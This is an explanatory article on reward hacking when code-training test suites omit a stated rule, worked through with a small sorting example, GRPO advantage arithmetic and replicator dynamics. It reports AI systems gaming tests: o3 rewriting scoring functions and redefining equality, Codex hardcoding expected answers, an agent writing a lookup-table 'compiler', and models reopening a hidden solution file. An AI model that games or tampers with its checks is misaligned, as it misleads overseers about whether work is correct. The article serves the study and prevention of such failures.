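# Reward Hacking Through Incomplete Test Suites

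## What does it mean for a test suite to miss a stated rule?

Reward hacking through incomplete test suites is a problem in training language models to write code. Developers usually score each program the model writes by running tests on it, and the model is trained to increase this score, called the reward. The tests seldom cover everything the task requires. If no test checks a rule in the task description, a program can break that rule and still receive full reward, and training then treats the program as a success.

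The *specification* is everything the task asks of the program, as written for the model. A *unit test* runs a small piece of code on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A *test suite* is the set of such tests for a task. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) writes a suite T as a list of pairs, each with an input I and the correct output O, and gives the standard reward for a program C:

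$$R(C, T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C \text{ returns } O_i \text{ on input } I_i \text{ for every pair } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The paper defines this reward for an "assumed ideal test suite", but trainers have to use the suite they have. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, notes that some training pipelines set the reward to the fraction of tests passed instead of all or nothing. A *checker* (many papers say "verifier") is whatever turns an output into a reward, and on coding tasks it is usually a test suite.

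In reinforcement learning on code, the model receives a specification and writes several programs for it, which differ because the model picks each piece of text partly at random. The trainer runs the tests on every program, records the rewards, and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded programs more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. The cycle then repeats. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes this cycle for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method. In GRPO, the programs sampled for one task form a *group*, and the update depends on how each program's reward compares with the group's average. Zhang trained with groups of eight, on short Python exercises with about three tests each.

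Tests can affect a model's training even if the model never sees them. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes training environments that developers build from real software repositories, where the model gets a description of a bug and a hidden test suite decides the reward. The model knows the task only through this specification, but the training update depends on the test results.

### Why passing tests is weaker than being correct

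The gap between passing tests and being correct is much older than language models. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying all 2^54 possible inputs would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore samples a negligible fraction of the inputs and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

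The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out two exceptions to this conclusion. One can prove a function correct by trying every input if the inputs are few enough, and a passed test does show that the function is correct for the input it tried. But most functions worth writing accept far too many inputs to try them all. A function that takes a list, for instance, has to work for lists of any length.

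No finite test suite can determine a program's behaviour on all inputs, because a program can pass any suite of input–output pairs by storing them in a table. It returns the stored answer for each tested input and nonsense for everything else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents large programming tasks with visible tests, and one agent produced such a program, a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs.

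An *omitted test* is a narrower and more avoidable fault. The specification states a testable rule, but the suite contains no test for it.

### A constructed example

The following task is an invented one, kept small enough to check by hand. The model must write a function `top_scores(records, k)`, where `records` is a list of names with scores. The specification has three rules:

1. Return the `k` best records in descending order of score.
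2. Break ties alphabetically by name.
3. Leave the input list unchanged.

The suite has four tests, two for rule 1 and two for rule 2.

```python
# Rule 1
assert top_scores([("Ana", 5), ("Ben", 9), ("Cy", 7)], 2) == [("Ben", 9), ("Cy", 7)]
assert top_scores([("Dee", 3), ("Eli", 8)], 1) == [("Eli", 8)]
# Rule 2
assert top_scores([("Gus", 6), ("Fay", 6)], 2) == [("Fay", 6), ("Gus", 6)]
assert top_scores([("Kim", 4), ("Ida", 9), ("Hal", 4)], 2) == [("Ida", 9), ("Hal", 4)]
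```

Suppose the model writes these three programs:

```python
# Program A
def top_scores(records, k):
    ranked = sorted(records, key=lambda r: (-r[1], r[0]))
    return ranked[:k]

# Program B
def top_scores(records, k):
    records.sort(key=lambda r: (-r[1], r[0]))
    return records[:k]

# Program C
def top_scores(records, k):
    ranked = sorted(records, key=lambda r: r[1], reverse=True)
    return ranked[:k]
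```

In Python, `sorted` builds a new list, while `.sort` rearranges the existing one. Program A sorts a copy by score and then by name, and follows all three rules. Program B uses the same ordering but sorts the caller's own list, which breaks rule 3. Program C sorts a copy by score alone, so people with equal scores stay in their original order, which breaks rule 2.

| Program | Rule 1 tests | Rule 2 tests | Reward | A test for rule 3, if there were one |
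|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes both | passes both | 1 | would pass |
| B | passes both | passes both | 1 | would fail |
| C | passes both | fails both | 0 | would pass |

A is a *compliant program*, which passes the tests and follows every stated rule. B is a *violating program*, which passes the tests but breaks a stated rule, and C is a *failing program*. B and C each break exactly one rule, but the tests check only the rule that C breaks. B therefore gets full reward, while C gets none (or half, if the reward is based on the fraction of tests passed).

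B's fault can cause errors in other code. Suppose the rest of the software keeps `records` in order of arrival and prints it after calling `top_scores`. The printout is right with A, but with B it is ranked by score, and the error shows up far from the function that caused it.

More tests of the same kind would not catch this. For every list of records, B returns exactly what A returns, so a million further input–output pairs would leave the two programs level. The suite compares return values, and B goes wrong in what it does to the list. The missing test has to look there:

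```python
records = [("Ana", 5), ("Ben", 9)]
top_scores(records, 1)
assert records == [("Ana", 5), ("Ben", 9)]
```

With this test restored, the five tests form the *complete suite*. The suite is complete only with respect to the three rules, so it would still accept a lookup table that covered the tests' inputs and did not modify the list.

A *false positive* occurs when a checker accepts a wrong output, such as a program that violates a stated rule. B will pass the four tests every time the model writes it, so, as Zhang stresses, false positives like this do not behave like random noise in the rewards. Real suites have such gaps too. Zhang cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which at least a quarter of the tasks examined accepted some wrong solution.

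### Neighbouring faults

Three other problems look much like an untested rule, because in each the reward doesn't match the program's quality, but they need different fixes.

Sometimes the rule was never stated. Without rule 3 in the specification, B would be a compliant program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a case from training on Dafny, a language whose tools try to prove mathematically that a program meets its written conditions. For one task, the written condition required only that the returned number not be negative. The proof checker worked correctly, and trivial programs earned reward because they met the specification. A better checker would not have helped, because the specification itself needed to be stronger.

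A test can also be wrong. If the third test above expected Gus before Fay, it would reject A and B, and C would pass it. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found nine such problems among 154 hard programming puzzles. In these, either the tests accepted only one of several valid answers, or some test cases contradicted the problem statement. In at least one problem the expected answer was arbitrary, so an honest program had almost no chance of passing. Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, hardcoded the expected answers in four of these nine problems and in only one of the other 145. Nine problems is a small sample, but the large difference suggests that a wrong test can push a model towards cheating. An omitted test doesn't create that pressure, because a program that keeps every rule, as A does, still earns full reward.

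A program can also tamper with the scoring. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes runs of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's code replaced the scoring function with one that always gave a perfect score, or redefined equality so that any comparison with the right answer came out true. A version for `top_scores` would return a special object that compares as equal to everything. It would pass all four tests, and also the fifth, because it leaves the list unchanged. Restoring the omitted test therefore catches B but not tampering, which the trainer has to prevent by isolating or hardening the scoring code.

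*AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar distinction between flawed reward signals, which call for changing what earns reward, and badly constrained environments, which call for fixing bugs or enforcing limits, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Hardcoded answers are near that boundary, because a lookup table leaves the tests unchanged but makes sense only as a response to them. Deshpande and colleagues put hardcoded answers in a separate category, "test case targeting", distinct from both test modification and the gaming of gaps in coverage. B is less conspicuous than any of these because it contains a general algorithm, would work on inputs nobody has tried, and has nothing in its text that refers to a test.

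### Does an honest mistake count as reward hacking?

*AI Finds A Way* defines reward hacking as the discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". METR uses the term for any way a model cheats on a task, and so applies it to o3's rewritten scoring function. B is harder to classify because the same program could have two explanations. A model might write `.sort` because it has worked out that no test checks the list, or out of habit, having lost track of rule 3.

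One camp defines reward hacking by the effect of the reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare a proxy reward, which is used in training, with the true reward, which measures what the designers want. The proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The four-test suite fails this condition. Let the true reward be 1 for a program that passes the complete suite and 0 otherwise. A model that writes A half the time and C half the time has an expected reward of 0.5 on both measures. A model that writes B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time has a higher expected proxy reward, 1, but a lower expected true reward, 0.4. This result does not depend on what either model knew. Skalse and colleagues also show that leaving terms out of a reward usually does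 not make it unhackable, so a suite can be hackable even if its only flaw is that it is too narrow.

Later work on this side applies the word to single outputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call any incorrect response that the checker accepts a hack, because the training objective depends only on how often the checker accepts and so treats a hack the same as a correct program. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests of the same specification. This measure counts both the lookup-table compiler and programs whose features merely fail to work together.

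The other camp reserves the term for something closer to cheating. METR had a case very like B, in which a task told models to use only a small set of permitted operations. Many runs used forbidden ones, the scorer often missed it, and the scores were often very high. METR left the task out of its count of reward hacking because it could not tell whether the models had learned to break the rule for reward or had simply forgotten the instruction. It had better evidence in another case. After o3 produced a plan to copy the precomputed answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Gabor and colleagues also consider how a model tried to solve the task. They count a legitimate attempt that misses an edge case as a false alarm of their hidden tests, and they put crude heuristics, which they allow might be a "best effort", in a separate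 class from reward hacking.

Repetition can also be evidence of intent. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid the solution to a word game in a file and let models play ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones. A model that had opened the file once almost always opened it again, which is hard to explain as an accident. Repetition would be weak evidence of intent for B, because writing `.sort` out of habit would also produce it.

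The case for the intent-based definition is strongest where calling every gap hacking would mislead. Zhao and colleagues find larger gaps in weaker models than in stronger ones. Counting every gap as hacking would mean that weaker models hack more, but they also make more mistakes, and the measure cannot separate mistakes from hacking. Intent does not affect the training update, however. B earns the same reward whether or not the model wrote it knowingly, and as Gui puts it, training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its purpose just as it would reinforce a real solution.

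The LessWrong post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes splitting the term in two. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* means that a model learns during training to earn high reward through a strategy the developers would not have wanted to reward. *Task gaming* means that a model cheats on a task it was given, whatever the cause; the post
 counts all of METR's examples as task gaming, including o3's rewritten scoring function. Either can occur without the other. A faulty reward can reinforce flattery, which involves no cheating on a task, and models have learned to cheat from reading documents about reward hacking, with no faulty reward involved. The post would keep "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a misspecified reward. On that usage, B can be an instance even if the model meant no harm, but nobody can establish this from the program alone. They would also need to know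 which test suite determined the reward during training and what the model learned to write as a result.

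## How can a program that breaks a rule earn the highest reward in its group?

GRPO converts each reward into an *advantage*, which is how far the reward lies above or below the average of its group, measured in standard deviations. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, samples G answers to one question, gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and defines the advantage of answer i as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

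Here μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, an older method, trains a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

### A group of eight

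Suppose the model writes eight programs for the `top_scores` task. Two are like A, which follows all three rules. Three are like B, which reorders the caller's list and so breaks the untested rule 3. The other three are like C, which ignores the tie-breaking rule and fails both of its tests. If a program must pass all four tests to earn reward, A and B get 1 and C gets 0. The mean is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, which gives

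$$\hat{A}_A = \hat{A}_B = \frac{1 - 0.625}{0.484} = +0.775, \qquad \hat{A}_C = \frac{0 - 0.625}{0.484} = -1.291$$

B ties with A for the highest reward in the group. If the omitted test is restored, only the two A programs earn reward. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433, so each A program gets a normalized reward of +1.732, while B and C programs each get -0.577.

Paying the fraction of tests passed does not change the first result. C now earns 0.5 for passing two tests of four, which raises the mean to 0.8125 and halves the standard deviation to 0.242, and the advantages come out exactly as before. This happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards. If k of the G programs have the higher one, the formula reduces to

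$$\hat{A}_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

The size of the gap between the two rewards has cancelled out, and only the head count matters.

Partial credit makes a difference once the trainer restores the omitted test. A then passes all five tests, B passes four and C passes three, so the group contains three different rewards.

| Program | Number in group | Four tests, either reward | Complete suite, all or nothing | Complete suite, fraction passed |
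|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +0.775 | +1.732 | +1.441 |
| B | 3 | +0.775 | -0.577 | +0.160 |
| C | 3 | -1.291 | -0.577 | -1.121 |

In the last column, B fails the restored test but still scores slightly above the group's average. This gives it a small positive advantage, so the update still encourages it.

Because A and B tie, the advantage contains no information about rule 3, and Zhang notes the same of real suites when right and wrong programs both pass. A summary of the checker's accuracy can hide this. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe a checker by J, the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. They show that the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ. In the group above, the four tests accept every A and half of the bad programs (all of B, none of C), so J is 0.5 and the gap is 0.5/0.484, or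 1.03. By this measure, the checker favours good programs fairly well. But the average for bad programs combines B at +0.775 with C at -1.291, and J is zero for A against B alone.

The tie doesn't make the update neutral about rule 3 either. *DeepSeekMath* gives a program's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. B's `.sort` therefore gets +0.775 along with the rest of B. C's `sorted`, which is the right way to follow rule 3, gets -1.291 because C has a fault elsewhere.

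If the model writes the code straight away, all eight programs are identical up to the first word of the function body, which is `ranked` in A and C and `records` in B. Under the four tests, the advantages sum to 2 × 0.775 - 3 × 1.291 = -2.32 for programs beginning with `ranked` and 3 × 0.775 = +2.32 for those beginning with `records`. Leaving aside any adjustment for length, this group therefore pushes the model towards `records`, the opening that breaks the rule. Under the complete suite with all-or-nothing reward, the sums are +1.73 for `ranked` and -1.73 for `records`. The direction of the push under the four tests depends on the failing programs. If the three C programs had also sorted in place, the group would have pushed the model towards `ranked`. Omitting a test pushes the model towards breaking the rule when the programs that break it pass the other tests more often than the programs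 that keep it.

### Groups with no compliant program

On a harder task, the model may write no programs like A. If a group has three B programs and five C programs, the mean reward is 0.375, so each B gets an advantage of +1.291 and each C gets -0.775. The B programs rank higher even though they break the untested rule, because the C programs follow that rule but fail a tested one.

When fewer programs in a group pass, each passing program gets a larger advantage. If one B program passes and seven C programs fail, the B program's advantage is +2.646. In Zhang's training runs, only wrong programs passed in about 12 to 14% of the groups that had at least one passing program.

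With the complete suite and all-or-nothing reward, the same group of three B and five C would produce no update. Every program would get 0, so the mean would be 0, and so would each reward minus the mean. (The standard deviation would also be 0, but Rad and colleagues add a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Leaving out the test therefore turns a group that would produce no update into one in which only programs that break the rule are rewarded.

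Groups with equal rewards are common. Bay and Yearick (2026) call them silent in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They give the probability that a group of G answers is silent as p^G + (1-p)^G, where p is the model's probability of passing the task. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 maths problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a variant of GRPO, treats such groups as wasted computation. Its trainer samples extra questions and discards those whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

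When a group contains only A and B, all eight programs pass and get reward 1, so the update doesn't change the balance between A and B. For the update to favour B, something other than the tests would have to distinguish the two programs.

### When a tie becomes a strict preference

Trainers may reward more than passing tests, for instance by adding a bonus for fast or short programs. B would do slightly better than A on both, because it sorts the existing list without using time and memory to copy it, and its code is a few characters shorter. Whenever following an untested rule makes a program do worse on something else the reward measures, programs that break the rule earn more than programs that follow it.

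Suppose a group has three A programs and five B programs, and each B earns a bonus of 0.1. The rewards are 1 and 1.1, the mean is 1.0625, and the standard deviation is only 0.0484. Each A gets an advantage of -0.0625/0.0484 = -1.291, and each B gets +0.0375/0.0484 = +0.775. Failing and passing programs got these same advantages in the first group, so GRPO now discourages a program that follows every rule as strongly as it earlier discouraged one that failed its tests.

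A smaller bonus would barely help, because the size of the gap between two rewards cancels out when the advantages are calculated. A bonus of 0.01 gives almost exactly the same advantages. Only the constant ε weakens the effect, and only when the gap is tiny. With ε at 0.0001, a bonus of 0.001 would keep about 83% of the full effect, and a bonus of 0.0001 would keep about a third.

This changes when the group includes failing programs. If B earns the same 0.1 bonus in the original group of two A, three B and three C, most of the standard deviation comes from the gap between passing and failing. A then gets +0.656, B +0.850 and C -1.287. B still gets more than A, but the update encourages both. A small bonus is therefore most harmful on tasks where the model already passes the tests every time, because the bonus is then the only source of differences in reward.

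Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") is a variant that uses the reward minus the mean, without dividing by σ. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because the division gives extra weight to questions whose rewards hardly vary. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that dividing by a small σ can make the updates unstable. Dr. GRPO still favors B over A, but in proportion to the bonus. In the group of three A and five B, A gets an advantage of -0.0625 and B gets +0.0375. In the first group, where the gap in reward was ten times as large, C gets -0.625 and the passing programs get +0.375.

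*What Broke & Why* (2026) overstates the effect of the division when it says that GRPO favours nearly decided groups, such as seven to one, over contested ones. The odd program out does get a larger advantage, 2.646 in size against 1 in an even split, but the update as a whole does not favour these groups. Bay and Yearick prove that for rewards of 0 and 1 the GRPO update equals σ times the difference between the average direction that favours passing programs and the average direction that favours failing ones. This multiplier is largest for an even split, and under Dr. GRPO it becomes σ². If the difference in direction is held fixed, a seven-to-one group has 44% of the weight of an even one under Dr. GRPO and 66% under GRPO, so the division narrows the gap but the even group still has more weight.

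Dr. GRPO lowers B's advantage in the group of three B and five C from +1.291 to +0.625, but B is still the only program with a positive advantage. *DAPO*'s filter doesn't help either, because it keeps groups that contain both passes and failures. If the trainer applies the filter as the paper defines it, by counting correct answers, it would discard the group of three A and five B despite the bonus. A filter that discarded only groups with equal rewards would keep that group.

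The original GRPO objective also breaks ties without a bonus, because it divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Liu and colleagues point out that this gives shorter correct answers larger updates and penalises long wrong answers less. Dr. GRPO removes this division too. For `top_scores`, the division would slightly favour B, but the direction depends on the task. In the two model families where Zhang compared lengths, the wrong programs that passed were 24 to 29 tokens longer than the right ones, so dividing by length would have favoured the right ones.

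### The same ranking without training

The trainer computes the advantages from programs the model has already written, before changing any weights, so this arithmetic doesn't require the model to have learned anything. A developer who never trains the model and only keeps programs that pass the tests would also favour B over C.

Suppose a model writes A, B and C in the proportions of the first group, and the developer asks it for programs one at a time until one passes. The developer throws away every C, so the program that passes is A with probability 2/5 and B with probability 3/5. More attempts reduce the chance that no program passes, which is about 2% after four, but they don't change the odds between A and B.

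Researchers in automated program repair met this problem about a decade ago. Their tools took a program with a bug and a test suite that exposed it, generated many candidate patches, and accepted one that passed. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches reported for three such tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch *plausible* if it gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and reserved *correct* for a stricter standard. They found that most of the reported patches were not plausible, because of errors in the software that had evaluated them. The overwhelming majority were incorrect, and were each equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality.

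If a feature crashes on one input and no test needs the feature to work, a patch can stop the crash and pass the suite by deleting the feature. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that could only delete functionality. It produced at least as many plausible patches as the three earlier tools, and at least as many correct ones. Much of the earlier tools' apparent success therefore required only a search and a suite that accepted deletions, not an ability to repair programs.

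Earlier evaluations of automated program repair used the same tests to produce a patch and to judge it, so they couldn't distinguish a correct patch from one that merely fit those tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues used student programs with two independent test suites, one to guide the repair and the other to judge the result. On programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Novice programmers also overfitted to the tests, and the tools did no worse. Motwani, Soto and colleagues later found overfitting on real Java programs too, in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*. A language model trained by reinforcement learning is a very different kind of system, but its programs are accepted in the same way, and the same remedy applies, which is to judge them with tests that weren't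 used to select them.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect with language models while testing whether a weak model could match a strong one by trying until its program passed. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises, and checked them with each set's original tests. They then ran the programs that passed through much larger test suites. One program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

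With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of resampling reaches a ceiling equal to the probability that a program is correct given that it passes. If a stronger model's first-attempt accuracy is above a weaker model's ceiling, no amount of resampling the weaker model can match it. In the `top_scores` example the ceiling is 40%, so a model that wrote A half the time would beat any amount of resampling. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had lower ceilings, and that several could not reach the single-attempt accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o at any budget. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, as one would expect if the test suites are the cause.

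More attempts can make the result worse. Across a benchmark, the share of false positives rises with the number of attempts, even though the attempts are independent. The model solves the easy tasks early, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues treated a false positive as four times as bad as a correct program is good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. The share of false positives rose steeply for some models and gradually for others, and they could not explain the difference.

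They also tested rules of the kind that B breaks. Their prompts asked the models to follow conventions, such as a naming style, that the test suites did not check. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite broke these conventions more often than programs that passed both. So a program with one fault that the original tests miss is more likely to have another, though this correlation doesn't show that one fault causes the other.

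Later work still finds this ceiling and explains its cause more precisely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report a theoretical result for checkers that give a graded score and let the user choose how strict to be. The highest accuracy that resampling can reach depends on how many correct answers the checker still accepts when it is strict enough to accept almost no wrong ones. Measurements with few attempts cannot predict this maximum. For `top_scores`, no degree of strictness helps, because A and B both have a perfect score on the four tests.

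Two further results separate the effect of selection from that of training. Zhang sampled new programs from three models before any training and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. For nine of eleven recurring errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the accepted wrong programs from the training runs. Zhang also cites Zhou (2026), who used a language model as the judge instead of a test suite. Training against the judge inflated the scores, but so did sampling several answers and keeping the one the judge scored highest, which does not change the model's weights.

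Developers also use this kind of filtering to make training data. They sample many answers, keep the ones that pass, and train a model on those. Stroebl and colleagues warn that an imperfect checker puts wrong programs into the data as examples of correct ones.

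## Does rewarding these programs make them more frequent?

The sign of a program's advantage tells us whether one update pushes its probability up or down. Training repeats these updates many times, and the trainer can reward only programs that the model writes, so the result depends on how common each kind of program is during training. For `top_scores`, training on the four tests makes B more common among all the programs the model writes. Whether B also becomes more common relative to A, which earns the same reward, depends on how the trainer turns advantages into changes in the model.

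### From advantage to probability

Suppose that on a given task the model writes only a fixed set of program types, and writes type i with probability p_i. Real models produce a huge number of variants, but most differ only in names and layout, and Rad and colleagues make the same simplification. Each type has a score z_i, called a logit, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities, p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}.

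A simple update adds ηA_i to each logit, where A_i is the type's expected advantage and η is the step size. The new probability is then

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, e^{\eta A_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\eta A_j}}$$

When η is small, e^{ηA_i} is close to 1 + ηA_i, and the change in probability comes to

$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta\, p_i\,(A_i - \bar{A}), \qquad \bar{A} = \sum_j p_j A_j$$

This is the *replicator equation* from evolutionary game theory, where p_i is a type's share of a population and A_i is its fitness. A type's share grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below, in proportion to its current share. In training, reward takes the place of fitness. If the advantage is reward minus the mean reward r̄, as in Dr. GRPO, the equation becomes Δp_i ≈ η p_i (r_i - r̄).

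A type with probability zero stays at zero, so in this model training can't produce a new way to break a rule. The probabilities of two types with equal advantages change by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Three results give good reasons to study this particular update. Rad and colleagues show that it gives the best trade-off between expected advantage and a penalty for moving away from the current model, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ). *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives it from the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in probabilities rather than in logits. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that an idealised version of PPO also takes this form when the steps become very small.

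### A, B and C over a whole run

If the model's starting probabilities match the proportions in the earlier group of eight, they are 0.25 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.375 for C. A and B each receive a reward of 1, and C receives 0. With a step size of 1 and advantages equal to reward minus the mean reward, each update divides the odds of C by e, or about 2.7.

| Updates | A | B (violation rate) | C | All wrong programs (B + C) | Violation share, B / (A + B) |
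|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.328 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.672 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.555 | 0.075 | 0.630 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.396 | 0.593 | 0.011 | 0.604 | 0.60 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.60 |

As C's probability falls toward zero, the probabilities of A and B rise in proportion to their existing values, which are in a 2:3 ratio. A therefore approaches 0.40 and B approaches 0.60.

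Three accurate measures of this run lead to different conclusions about the effect of training. The share of programs that are wrong falls from 75% to 60%, which is an improvement. But programs that break the rule become 1.6 times as common among all samples. Among programs that pass the tests, the share that break the rule stays at 60%. The reward rises from 0.625 to 1, which looks like complete success.

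On the complete suite, only A earns reward, and the same update raises A to 0.948 after four steps and leaves B at 0.026. So although B's share of the passing programs stays flat when the test is omitted, the omission matters a great deal in this example, because the test would have nearly eliminated B.

### The update rule decides what happens to a tie

The most direct way to raise expected reward is gradient ascent on the logits. The derivative with respect to logit i is p_i(r_i - r̄), so a plain gradient step changes each logit by η p_i A_i, whereas the earlier update added η A_i. The extra factor p_i appears because the model writes common types more often, and each copy in the group contributes to the update. The natural gradient cancels this factor.

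With the original group's normalized advantages and a step size of 1, a plain step raises A's logit by 0.25 × 0.775 = 0.194 and B's by 0.375 × 0.775 = 0.290. The ratio of B to A grows from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^{0.097} = 1.65, and the violation share rises from 0.600 to 0.623. The tests score A and B identically, so B gains on A only because it was more common to begin with.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives the general form of this result. For two equally rewarded types, the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities, so an early lead keeps growing. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for gradient training on a mixture of fixed behaviours. Behaviours with less than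 the highest reward die out, and among those tied for the highest, the most common one keeps growing relative to the others.

The effect is large if training goes on long enough. When training follows the plain gradient in very small steps from the same starting point, the violation share is 0.67 by the time failing programs make up 10% of the output, 0.80 at 1%, and 0.91 at 0.1%. In the limit, only B remains. But the same mechanism would have favoured A if A had been the more common type at the start, so a missing test doesn't always push a model towards breaking the rule.

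Chance can also break the tie. The equations describe average changes, but a real group contains only a few programs, so the actual changes fluctuate. Rad and colleagues compare these fluctuations to genetic drift in a small population. Lochab and colleagues used GRPO to train a toy model with a handful of possible outputs, three of which earned reward. Even when those three started out equally likely, the model eventually concentrated on an arbitrary one of them. Once a type becomes rare, it has difficulty recovering because it is rarely sampled. With groups of eight, a type with probability 1% appears in fewer than one group in twelve.

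Programs also share text, which a model of separate types ignores. When C fails, the update penalizes its opening word, `ranked`, which A needs as well. If the model chooses the opening word first and then the rest, with a separate set of logits for each choice, the same plain gradient step raises the violation share from 0.600 to 0.660. If C began with `records` instead, as B does, the step would lower the share to 0.582.

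Neither update rule describes real training exactly, because a neural network adjusts millions or billions of shared weights rather than one logit per program. Zhang's measurements on MBPP showed a roughly flat trend, which is closer to the replicator equation than to a runaway gain for B. Both rules also omit features of real trainers such as clipping, which limits how much a single update can reinforce a change in a program's probability. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no effect on the leading term when the steps are small enough.

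The other is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the most common form of this penalty, the optimum multiplies each type's starting probability by e^{r_i/β}, where β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. A and B have the same reward, so at the optimum they are in their starting ratio of two to three. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) works out the optimum for a penalty that measures the divergence in the opposite direction, and equally rewarded strategies keep their starting proportions there too. Either penalty would limit the drift towards B, but it would keep the violation share near 0.60 rather than reduce it.

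A penalty also doesn't help much once B earns slightly more. *All Work And No Play* bounds how strong the penalty must be relative to the gap in reward. Suppose a model writes A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, and B gets the speed bonus of 0.1 from the earlier example. With a penalty weight of 0.01, B makes up at least 96% of the output after training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in general, the penalty opposes the pressure to concentrate but doesn't remove it, so trainers have to tune the penalty's weight carefully.

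*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* and Lochab and colleagues both propose training methods that keep a model producing several rewarded answers. The first divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability, and the second adds a term that spreads probability evenly over the accepted answers. These methods are useful when every accepted answer is correct, but when a test is omitted, B counts as an accepted answer too. If the method treated A and B as one outcome each, it would push the violation share toward 0.50. That would be an improvement on 0.60 but a serious setback for a model that already wrote A 95% of the time.

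### Does a mostly accurate checker drive out wrong answers?

Rad and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about imperfect tests. Their theory uses J, the checker's acceptance rate for good answers minus its rate for bad ones. Let w be the total probability of wrong answers. They derive

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2\, S$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward and S is a positive number that depends on how concentrated the good and bad answers are. Every factor other than J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the average change is zero, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. They sum this up by saying that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate.

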